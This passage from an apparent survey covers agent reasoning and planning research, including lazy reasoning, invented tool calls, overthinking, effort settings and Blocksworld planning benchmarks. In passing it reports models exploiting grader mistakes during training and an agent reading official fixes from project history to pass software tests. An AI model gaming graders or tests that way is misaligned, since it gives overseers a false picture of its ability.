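With Python, the finished models scored 96.7% and 99.2% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 82.5% and 88.8% for the original models without it. Without tools, the finished models kept most of their reasoning ability and improved on BeyondAIME, but the smaller model's AIME score fell to 79.2%. The recipe covers a single tool that changes nothing outside a sandbox, on problems with one correct answer. An agent that chooses among many tools for a customer must also work out what the request involves.

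### Reasoning at length without dividing the task

Xu and colleagues (not the Xu who developed ReWOO) studied this problem in the Qwen3 models, using version 3 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCLv3) and τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Reasoning helped when a single request needed several independent calls. In multi-turn conversations, the models reasoned at length but did worse than xLAM2, a family of models trained specifically to use tools.

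To find out why, Xu and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model attempt each request 20 times and sorted its thoughts into four types: dividing the task, reconsidering, verifying and deducing. In the long conversations, the model hardly ever divided the task and constantly reconsidered. They call this "lazy reasoning" and count a reasoning trace as lazy if it has more than 300 tokens and more than three reconsiderations.

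In one example, a user wants a travel budget of 50,000 yuan, but the budget tool accepts only dollars. The model concludes several times that it must convert the amount first, but then writes both calls at once. Because the conversion has not run yet, it gives the budget tool the placeholder "exchanged_value" instead of a number. After D-CORE training, the model lists two subtasks, converts the money, reads the result of $7,142.86 and sets the budget.

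The first stage of D-CORE trains this behaviour without a stronger teacher model. The model receives a request with the correct tool calls and works backwards to a list of subtasks. It then reasons through each subtask separately, and a program joins the pieces into one trajectory and checks the calls against the correct ones. Xu and colleagues trained the model on 40,000 of these trajectories.

This made the model's attempts so similar that they often earned identical rewards. Ordinary GRPO then has nothing to learn from, so the second stage, which used 5,000 examples, replaces the resulting zero advantages with a small bonus:

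bonus = min(α × H, δ)

H is the entropy of the model's prediction at a token, which measures how uncertain the model was about what to write next. Uncertainty is high at words such as "but" and "perhaps", so the bonus encourages the model to reconsider. The constants α and δ, set to 0.1 and 0.5, keep the bonus small. The bonus does not depend on whether the attempts were right, which is a weakness when all of them failed.

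| Version of the 8-billion-parameter model | BFCLv3, several turns | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3 | 33.0% | 29.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 26.8% | 31.5% |
| First stage only | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| First stage, then ordinary GRPO | 67.4% | 45.2% |
| Both D-CORE stages | 63.8% | 47.6% |

Reinforcement learning helped far more once the model had learned to divide tasks. Reinforcement learning alone lowered the score for long conversations, even with a reward for each call. The bonus contributed much less. With it, the model did slightly better on τ-bench than with ordinary GRPO but worse on long conversations. Its average over the two benchmarks rose from 55.6% to 57.6%.

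D-CORE raised the overall BFCLv3 score of the 8-billion-parameter model from 66.3% to 77.7% and that of the 14-billion-parameter model from 65.9% to 79.3%. In long conversations, the share of the smaller model's errors that involved lazy reasoning fell from 45% to 6%. The specialised xLAM2 model of the same size still did better in long conversations, at 69.1%. But on ACEBench, a test unlike the training data, xLAM2 scored 34.8%, compared with 65.9% for the original Qwen3 and 75.2% for the D-CORE version.

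These results support teaching a model to divide tasks, but they are weaker evidence about what caused the original failures. Xu and colleagues found about the same amount of reasoning and reconsidering in correct and incorrect attempts at long conversations. Lazy reasoning may therefore be a symptom of not knowing how to proceed.

### Calls to tools that do not exist

Training can also make an agent too ready to act. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested whether models report that they lack the right tool. They wrote requests that each needed one of 296 tools, then withheld that tool. The model had no tools in one test and only an irrelevant one in the other, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Another model judged whether each reply invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

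| Model | No tools | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| The same, trained to call tools without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| The same, trained to reason and then call tools | 90.2% | 100% |
| The same size, trained on R1's reasoning | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |

Invented calls also became more common when Yin and colleagues trained the chat model only on GSM8K word problems, which involve no tools. Learning to use tools too eagerly cannot explain that increase.

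Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning is most closely linked to the increase, because training without it had a much smaller effect. But the model also learned more when trained with reasoning. Its reward on the training task rose from 0.22 to 0.45 with reasoning and to only 0.28 without it, so the larger side effect may reflect more successful training. The Qwen3 comparison avoids this problem because it uses the same model with reasoning on and off. There, the difference is large when an irrelevant tool is available, but with no tools it is about 16 invented calls against 12, which could be chance. The requests in the no-tools test also named the missing tool, which may have led models to assume it existed.

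Xu and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen3 on BFCLv3, where reasoning made the models better at recognising requests that none of their tools could handle. The effect of reasoning therefore seems to depend on the test. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar dispute about false statements in general. Incomplete training, such as reinforcement learning alone, tends to increase them, but researchers disagree about fully trained models.

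A simpler explanation is that the training never rewarded the model for declining. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) accepts the findings of Yin and colleagues and argues that a model trained on GSM8K gets no reward unless it produces a number, so it learns to always give an answer. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) similarly argues that if tools are available in every training task, an agent can get into the habit of calling them, even for elementary arithmetic.

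This explanation suggests training on cases in which the right response is to decline. Yin and colleagues tried this by showing the model pairs of honest and invented replies. Invented calls fell from 90.2% to 55.8% when the model had no tools and from 100% to 71.4% when it had an irrelevant one, but the reward on ordinary tool tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. Instructing the model not to use tools it did not have barely helped. *ToolRLA* (2026) reports that invented calls fell from about 8% to under 1% after reinforcement learning. Its system also listed the valid tools at every step, rejected unknown names and trained the model on examples of recovering from such errors, so the drop was not due to reinforcement learning alone.

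Current models make fewer of these mistakes, but they still rely on habit. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four recent strong models requests for which the right tool was always available. The models chose a wrong or nonexistent tool in 3.9% to 8.6% of cases. When the researchers gave the right tool an unfamiliar name but kept its description, the error rates rose to between 19.6% and 31.4%. They also tested five published remedies on two smaller models. Each remedy reduced errors with the original names but increased them with the unfamiliar ones.

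A harness can catch some of these errors easily. If the traveller's agent calls hold_room, which is not among its six tools, the harness can return an error and the agent can try something else. A call to change_flight at the wrong moment is harder to catch, because the tool exists and the call is valid.

### Work without an automatic check

Nearly all the training described so far depends on a program that can score an attempt in seconds, partly because there are so many attempts to score. If a model made 16 attempts at each of DeepSeek's 85,000 tasks, a single pass through the tasks would produce 1.36 million trajectories. Human reviewers spending five minutes on each would need about 113,000 hours, or more than 50 working years. A program also applies the same standard every time, which matters when training compares attempts within a group.

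Mathematics and software repair suit this method because answers and tests already exist to check the results. A research report has no such check. Sang and colleagues note that how good a report is depends on qualities such as insight and critical analysis, which are hard to turn into a reward. They also warn that on the open web, rewarding only the outcome may reinforce false claims that happened to lead to a good score.

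One approach is to have a model grade the replies. For general tasks, DeepSeek gave each request its own rubric, or list of criteria, and had a reward model score replies against it. It also used rubrics for some search tasks, to reward helpfulness as well as factual accuracy. Model grading extends reinforcement learning to tasks that no simple program can check. But the grader can make mistakes, and the model being trained may learn to exploit them, as DeepSeek had already seen with R1.

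Ravikumar describes several projects that take another approach, training models with separate rewards for correct answers, wrong answers and admissions of not knowing. An agent trained this way could earn a higher reward by reporting that it found no suitable room than by booking a bad one.

The artificial environments turn open-ended tasks into tasks that a program can check. Planning a holiday normally has no single right answer, but a program can pass or fail an itinerary when the request consists of prices, ratings and rules against repetition. The verifier for the Hangzhou trip would accept an exhausting itinerary that meets every condition, because none of the conditions covers how tiring the trip is.

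## When to plan and how long to think

An agent that reasons between calls can change its plan after every result. In the rebooking example, this helped when the cheapest Monday room turned out to cost $660. If the room had cost what the agent expected, replanning would have used tokens and time without changing anything. An agent therefore has to decide when to replan and how much to reason each time.

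### Weighing a new plan against its cost

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, treat the decision as a comparison. At step t, the agent has a context cₜ and an old plan pₜ₋₁. Let V(cₜ, p) be the reward it can expect from then on if it follows plan p. The expected benefit of writing a new plan pₜ is

A_plan = E[V(cₜ, pₜ) − V(cₜ, pₜ₋₁)],

where E is the average over the plans the model might write. The cost has three parts:

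C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise.

The agent should plan when the benefit of planning, A_plan, is larger than its drawbacks, C_plan. C_plan has three parts. C_tokens grows with the length of the plan, C_latency is the harm done by the delay, and C_noise is the harm done by instability, since an agent that replans constantly may keep switching goals and reach none of them. Paglieri and colleagues make C_noise proportional to f × (1 − Q), where f is how often the agent replans and Q is the average quality of its plans, so frequent replanning adds little to C_noise if the plans are good.

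The rule describes the behaviour that training should produce. Agents do not calculate its quantities while they work, and Paglieri and colleagues do not measure C_noise directly.

Plans go out of date as the situation changes, and detailed plans usually do so sooner than general ones. "Find a pair of dates within the limit" still works whatever the search returns, but "take the Monday flight, then find a room" fails if the only room is the $660 one. How long to think also depends on the stakes. Suppose the agent is about to call change_flight and there is a 5% chance it has overlooked something, the mistake would cost $150, and another round of reasoning would catch it half the time. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.5 × $150 = $3.75, which is probably far more than the extra tokens cost. Before a search, the same mistake would only mean searching again, so the extra reasoning is hardly worth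 it.

### Planning before every move

Paglieri and colleagues tested how often an agent should plan in two games. In the first, which they built, the agent looks for a target in a network of points and sees only the connections near its position. The second is Crafter, a simple game similar to Minecraft in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights off creatures. They prompted Llama-3.3-70B, a chat model, to write a plan at fixed intervals and had it play 100 rounds of each game at each interval.

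In Crafter, the model scored 0.343 when it never planned, 0.379 when it planned every four steps and 0.349 when it planned before every step. Planning at every step used about 38,800 tokens per game, more than three times as many as planning every four steps. In the network game, the agent that always planned was the most likely to return to the point it had just left, as the idea of instability predicts, but the agent that never planned also doubled back a lot.

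How often an agent should plan depends on the model and the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in the network game the more it planned, perhaps because the game is too easy to need a plan. It also did badly in Crafter when it planned at every step, though partly because it confused the markers for plans with those it uses for its own reasoning. These results are good evidence against a rule of planning before every action, but not for any particular interval.

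Both games wait while the agent plans, so delay does no harm, but League of Legends is a fast online game that keeps running. In *LOLPlay* (2026), a test with 36 tasks from that game, no model completed more tasks at medium or high effort than at low effort. GPT-6 Astra took more than twice as long to respond at high effort as at low effort and completed a third fewer tasks. Delay is a plausible cause, but the experiment did not vary it separately from the amount of reasoning.

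### Learning when to plan

A model told to plan only when necessary usually ended up planning always or never, so Paglieri and colleagues trained a smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama model in two stages. The model first imitated 1,024 Crafter games played by the larger model, which had planned at intervals of 2 to 12 steps. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for progress in the game. Other versions skipped the first stage or imitated the same games with the plans removed.

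| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Never plans | Chooses when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Both | 0.298 | 0.387 |

The freedom to plan made the model worse when it had no examples to imitate. With both stages, it slightly beat the untrained larger model's best score and wrote 85% fewer tokens. Another model judged that the agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps, replaced 41% for a good reason, and did neither with about 40%.

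In a further experiment, the agent lost reward for every planning token it wrote. It planned less often and more briefly, but its score hardly changed. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that a trained agent absorbs much of its planning into its weights. If so, written plans may be most valuable during training. Written plans also let people steer the agent. It found diamonds, the final goal of the game, only when it followed plans written by a human.

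### One model with and without reasoning

*SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and four universities, tests DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without reasoning on 1,100 tasks in simulated smart homes. Two of the results suggest that reasoning helps with easy requests and hurts with hard ones. For direct commands in small homes, such as setting a water heater to 45 degrees, a tool-using agent succeeded 91% of the time with reasoning and 73% without it. For scheduling in the largest home, such as having lights come on whenever a sensor detects someone, it succeeded 40% of the time with reasoning and 50% without.

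The numbers of tasks behind these percentages, which follow from the sizes of the categories, tell a different story.

| Tasks, with tools | Solved with reasoning | Solved without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Direct commands, small homes | 68 of 75 | 55 of 75 |
| Scheduling, largest home | 12 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Direct commands, all homes | 131 of 150 | 121 of 150 |
| Scheduling, all homes | 96 of 150 | 91 of 150 |

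The apparent harm to scheduling is a difference of only three tasks. If reasoning had no effect, two independent runs of 30 such tasks would still differ by at least three about half the time. A gap of 13 in 75 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, although it is one of the largest among the 21 combinations of task type and home size. Across homes of all sizes, the model did better with reasoning on both kinds of task, so the comparison is no reason to turn reasoning off for complex scheduling.

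Over all 1,100 tasks, removing reasoning lowered the success rate by 7.3 percentage points when the agent could use tools, and by 18.3 points when the model received a description of the whole home and had to answer in one go. Tools seem to replace some reasoning, because an agent can look up the state of a lamp instead of picking it out of a long description. Even with tools, removing reasoning lowered success by 15 points on tasks that required the model to apply a user's earlier preferences.

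### Overthinking

A reasoning model can also reason when it should be looking. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, define overthinking in agents as relying too heavily on internal reasoning and failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. They describe three forms of it:

- **Analysis paralysis:** the agent keeps elaborating its plan and hardly acts. The traveller's agent might compare imaginary itineraries for several turns without searching for a fare.
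- **Rogue actions:** the agent issues several dependent actions at once and assumes that each will work. It might call change_flight and change_hotel together, using a room price it has only guessed.
- **Premature disengagement:** the agent stops because it predicts failure or success without checking. It might tell the traveller that no room fits the budget before it has looked for one.

Only the first of these necessarily involves long reasoning. In the other two, the agent treats a prediction as if it were a result. The Qwen3 model made the second type of mistake when it passed "exchanged_value" to a budget tool before the currency conversion had run.

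Cuadron and colleagues collected 4,018 trajectories from 19 models trying to fix software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each trajectory from 0 to 10 for overthinking, without showing it whether the fix had worked. Its scores agreed well with those of four experts on a sample of 20 trajectories. Reasoning models scored nearly three times as high as other models, and models with higher scores fixed fewer bugs.

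This correlation does not show that overthinking caused the failures, since a model may start to speculate because it is already stuck. More reasoning helped o1 overall, which fixed 29.1% of the bugs at high effort for $1,400 and 21.0% at low effort for $400. Running o1 twice at low effort and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score raised its success rate to 27.3%, for $800. The score therefore helps to pick out good attempts, which may be its most practical use.

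Newer models still overthink in some settings, though extra reasoning helps them more often than it hurts. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, going from low to high effort clearly improved five of ten models and left four about the same. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash got worse, falling from 13.5% to 3.0%. It repeated its reasoning and reached the 20-step limit in 92% of its failed attempts. Comparisons between models can mislead, because models in this test that wrote more reasoning generally did worse than those that wrote less, even though raising a given model's effort usually helped or made no difference.

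Other tests show similarly mixed results. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro completed an average of 3.4 out of five tool-use tasks at its lowest tested effort and all five at its highest. In a harder version, its average rose from 1.25 to 4.9. More effort also generally helped models control a simulated robot arm in *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), but Claude Opus 5's score fell from 12% at medium effort to 6% at high effort. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) finds that the same agent used too many tokens and tool calls on some tasks and reasoned too little to solve others.

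### Predicting what an action will do

An agent can make its plan easier to check by writing down what it expects each action to produce. Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, trained models to write plans of this form:

current state → action → predicted state → next action → predicted state → …

The model compares possible actions by predicting the states they would lead to, and chooses the sequence that seems to make the most progress towards the goal. For the trip, it might write that Monday's fare leaves at most $630 for the room, that it will search for rooms from Monday, and that it expects to find one for about $450. A result of $660 contradicts the prediction and exceeds the maximum, so the agent has a specific reason to plan again.

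At every turn, the model first decides whether to write a new plan, continue with the old one or act without one. The same language model makes this decision, predicts the outcomes and selects the tool call, all within its reasoning trace.

To create training examples, Deng and colleagues collected trajectories from DeepSeek-V3.2. Another model marked the turns that needed planning and added plans in the new format after the original reasoning. It limited plans for web searches to two steps because search results are hard to predict. The researchers then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate these examples, and trained it further with reinforcement learning.

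The finished model, SR²AM, averaged 71.3% on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, science, data analysis and web research. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is more than 20 times as large, scored 73.2% with the same tools. SR²AM also used 26% to 95% fewer reasoning tokens than other strong agents of its size. The most accurate of these, MiroThinker, scored 74.2% but used about 11,300 reasoning tokens per task, compared with about 5,500 for SR²AM.

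Those agents differ in training data as well as planning, so the savings cannot all be attributed to the new method. Deng and colleagues tested the method's parts by removing them from the imitation examples, before reinforcement learning.

| Version after imitation | Reasoning tokens | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 4,925 | 66.6% |
| Plans without predicted states | 4,602 | 65.2% |
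| No option to skip planning | 5,451 | 65.2% |
| Plans only, without ordinary reasoning | 1,188 | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2's original reasoning, no added plans | 3,844 | 65.3% |

Ordinary reasoning mattered much more than any part of the new structure. Imitating the original reasoning achieved nearly the same success rate as the complete method with 22% fewer tokens. The option to skip planning saved about 10% of the tokens, and predicting states added only 1.4 percentage points to the success rate. Each version attempted 330 questions three times, so differences of one or two points could be noise.

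The benefit may be larger during reinforcement learning. In a test with 8-billion-parameter models, the version with structured planning reached 56.2% after 400 training steps, compared with 47.6% for ordinary Qwen3, and used 34% fewer reasoning tokens. However, the structured version had first learned from a stronger model's examples, which gave it a head start.

Reinforcement learning made SR²AM's plans 23% longer, measured in steps, but the share of turns on which it wrote a plan rose only from about 84% to 86%. These rates are hard to compare with planning every fourth step in Crafter, because a turn here can be a whole web search or program, while a step in Crafter may only move the player one square.

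### Effort settings

Users control the amount of reasoning mainly through an effort setting. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) compares these settings in eight models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. The usual levels are none, low, medium, high, extra high and max, but not every model offers all of them.

The same label can refer to different mechanisms. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to respond to an effort keyword in their instructions, whereas the software that runs Qwen3 can cut off the model's reasoning at a token limit. Moonshot penalised Kimi K3 during training when it exceeded a token budget for a problem. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling with a numerical effort value and a penalty for each token, similar to C_tokens in the planning rule. None of these methods guarantees that a higher setting will improve results on a particular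 task.

An agent's effort setting affects its actions as well as its reasoning. On software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, going from low to extra high nearly doubled the number of model calls, from 14.7 to 28.4, and raised the average cost from $0.27 to $1.24. Agents also checked their own work more at higher effort. Switching reasoning off did not always save money. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna needed 21.5 calls, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost more than four times as much.

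Some of the apparent gain from high effort came from the model finding the answer rather than working it out. The software tasks included each project's history, which could contain the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra high. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra high effort fell from 77% to 59%.

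Returns also diminish at the highest levels. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran Kimi K3 at four levels on the same tasks from four benchmarks.

| Change in effort | Change in total tokens | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| None to low | 1.48 million fewer | Slightly better |
| Low to high | 0.99 million more | 69.7% to 78.4% |
| High to max | 0.80 million more | No measurable gain |

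A judge model considered 66% of the reasoning at max effort useful, although the extra reasoning usually didn't change the result. Zeng and colleagues also had a judge delete repetition and padding, such as restatements of the same plan before each step, while the agent worked. This removed 41% of Kimi K3's reasoning on SWE-bench Verified without lowering its success rate (89.0% before and 89.5% after). Deleting all the reasoning lowered it to 73.0%. On MCP-Atlas, a test with many unfamiliar tools, removing 46% of the reasoning lowered the success rate by 2.7 percentage points. These figures don't include the computation needed to run the judge at every turn.

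A better policy would give each task the effort it needs, but models struggle to predict how much that is. When Sun and colleagues asked models to choose an effort level from the task description, the models did no better overall than random choice. A model can learn more about a task's difficulty once it starts work. In *TuringSpace* (2026), a test with interactive visual puzzles, stronger models concentrated their reasoning on the harder puzzles, though they did not reason more overall than weaker ones.

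Sun and colleagues had more success starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if a check showed that the first attempt had failed. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 88.6% of the time with this method, compared with 83.0% when it always used the highest effort, and the cost was 17% lower. Part of the gain comes from having a second attempt, since results vary between runs. When its effort went from high to extra high, GPT-5.6 Sol failed eight tasks it had previously solved and solved five it had previously failed. Repeated runs on another benchmark suggest that such reversals are mostly chance.

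The rule also requires a reliable check and a first attempt that does no lasting damage, so it is better suited to an agent that can restore the original files than to one that changes bookings.

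## How good the plans are

An agent's failure at a task does not show whether the plan or its execution was at fault, so researchers measure planning by asking a model for a plan and checking the plan itself. A program can check plans for puzzles with certainty, but another language model usually judges plans that use everyday tools, and those scores are less certain.

### A planning problem that a program can check

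A planning domain lists the facts that can be true in a small world and the actions that change them. The most widely used domain is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table, holding only one at a time. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes Blocksworld's four actions, each of which has preconditions and effects (the changes it makes). A block is clear if nothing is on top of it.

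| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| pick up X | X is clear and on the table; the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
| unstack X from Y | X is clear and on Y; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear |
| stack X on Y | The hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y and clear; Y is not clear; the hand is empty |

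Suppose block A is on B, B is on C, and C and D are on the table. The goal is to have B on D and C on A. The shortest plan has six steps:

```
1. unstack A from B
2. put down A
3. unstack B from C
4. stack B on D
5. pick up C
6. stack C on A
```

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses a checking program that reads the actions, tests each action's preconditions against the current state, and confirms that the goal is true at the end. If a plan left out step 2, the program would reject step 3 because the hand would still be holding A. A human reader could easily miss the missing step, since the shorter plan still sounds sensible.

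Blocksworld is a standard example in artificial intelligence, so a model has probably read many solutions and a good deal of advice, such as putting every block on the table before building anything. To separate reasoning from recall, researchers replace all the names with meaningless strings:

```
unstack A B    needs   clear A,   on A B,      handempty
qz7 k1 m4      needs   w3 k1,     jf9 k1 m4,   p0
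```

The two lines have the same logical structure. A classical planner, a program that searches systematically for a sequence of actions, treats names as arbitrary labels, so it does equally well on both. A model that relies on what "unstack" means will do worse on the renamed version. The test isn't perfect, because a model may still recognise the puzzle from its structure.

### From five blocks to hundreds

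PlanBench, developed by Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues, made these problems a common test for language models. Its Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. In 2022 and 2023, chat models did badly even on problems this small, and renaming the actions and objects made the models fail almost completely. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the models were retrieving plans that looked right rather than working out what each action would do. In 2024 they tested o1, which did much better than earlier models.

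*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) gives some idea of how much the reasoning itself contributes. It tested nine models on 93 problems from five domains, including mixing drinks and operating an elevator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 63.4% of the problems with extended reasoning and 58.1% without it, a difference of only five problems, and took about four times as long when reasoning. Gemini 2 Flash solved 23.7%, and an experimental version built for reasoning solved 35.5%. The classical planner Fast Downward did much better than every model.

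That ranking did not last. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* and have since extended it to models from 2026. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks. Each model received a formal description of the domain and the task, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and a standard validation program checked its plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

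| Planner or model | Tasks solved | Tasks solved with everything renamed |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's first place is remarkable because DecStar and Scorpion Maidu had each won a track of the 2023 competition. But its lead depends on the choice of domains. It beat all three classical planners in four domains and lost to all three in the other four. Its best domain was Spanner, in which an agent collects spanners and tightens nuts. It solved all 45 tasks there, and Scorpion Maidu solved 30. Without Spanner, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 204 tasks to 200. In Rovers, which involves coordinating vehicles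 on another planet, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one with 1,729 steps for an elevator problem. Long plans aren't always complicated, because problems in many of these domains can be solved by repeating a pattern, such as fetching one passenger after another. But the model still has to track the state correctly through every step, which earlier models could not do for 16 steps.

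After renaming, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks and DeepSeek-R1 about 40% fewer, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. Corrêa and colleagues checked Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning for signs of recall and found that it regularly recognised four of the renamed domains, including Blocksworld, and never recognised the other four. Renaming reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If the model had relied on recall, it should have lost more tasks in the domains it did not recognise, so this is good evidence that it can plan from the rules alone.

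Reasoning training is a likely cause of the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, as Corrêa and colleagues suggest, but the two models also differ in other ways. The classical planners still need far less computing power, often solving a task within seconds on one processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run.

All of these scores count any valid plan, however wasteful. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, asked whether Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest one. They built Blocksworld problems whose shortest plan has a known length:

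shortest length = 2 × (blocks lying on top of the target blocks) + 2 × (number of target blocks − 1)

Moving each obstacle to the table takes two actions, and so does placing each target block except the bottom one. In one problem, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16, but block 3 has seven blocks on top of it and block 16 has three. The shortest plan moves these ten obstacles and then places block 3, which takes 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions.

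Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 target blocks, while the classical planners had difficulty at about 25. It used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, which suggests that it worked through the moves one by one. It also solved many problems after the researchers disguised the blocks as nodes in an abstract graph, although it began to fail on smaller problems.

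On problems with many target blocks, the model tested by Bohnet and colleagues produced a valid plan about 58% of the time and a shortest plan 21% of the time, although they describe it as following the optimum almost perfectly. The comparison also favors the model, because the planner that guarantees shortest plans had only 60 seconds per problem, and each tower contained at most one target block, which splits the problem into small independent pieces. When the researchers put two target blocks in each tower, the share of shortest plans fell to 10%.

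### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, before most of these results, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), argued that reasoning models had a basic limit. The researchers tested models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step, including a version of Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves.

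The experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with the chat model DeepSeek-V3. On the easiest puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones accuracy fell to almost zero with or without it. Two other findings attracted the most attention. The reasoning models wrote less reasoning as puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of their token budget left. They also failed at about the same puzzle size when the prompt contained a complete algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi.

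Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957. Marcus also conceded that the argument has a weakness, because many people make mistakes with eight disks.

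The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written largely by Claude Opus. It makes three main objections, some stronger than others.

The clearest error was in River Crossing, a puzzle about actors and their agents who share a small boat. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had counted the models' answers to such cases as failures. They dropped these cases from the revised paper, but reply that their models were already failing with three pairs, which needs only 11 moves. That is true of the models they tested, but in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the small cases. It also solved the puzzle for 100 pairs when the boat held four people. The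 hardest cases had four or five pairs and a boat for three, so difficulty depended on how few solutions existed rather than on the number of pairs.

Lawsen also objected that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long to write out. Thirteen disks need 8,191 moves, or some 82,000 tokens at about 10 tokens per move, which is more than the models' limit of 64,000. But the models were already failing at eight disks, which need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen's answer is that models cut their lists short before reaching the limit, and some did write that they would. This cannot be the main explanation, because the models usually made an illegal or wrong move long before they stopped, typically after 40 or 50 moves with eight disks. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the length problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position.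 It still struggled at around eight disks.

The third objection is the most interesting for agents. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks instead of a list of moves. They mostly wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to measure the success rate precisely. The models could therefore produce the method but failed to carry it out move by move. Shojaee and colleagues consider this irrelevant because they wanted to test reasoning, and a program for a familiar puzzle may come from the training data. They compare it to a student using software to do the integration in a mathematics exam.

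A later explanation makes the collapse itself look less mysterious. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest that a model's attention is always slightly inaccurate, and that a wrong token appears when these small errors add up past a threshold. Their formula for the accuracy a on a task of length c is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where γ and Γ are the incomplete and ordinary gamma functions, r measures the noise, and q is roughly the number of ways in which the model could plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 this becomes

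a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

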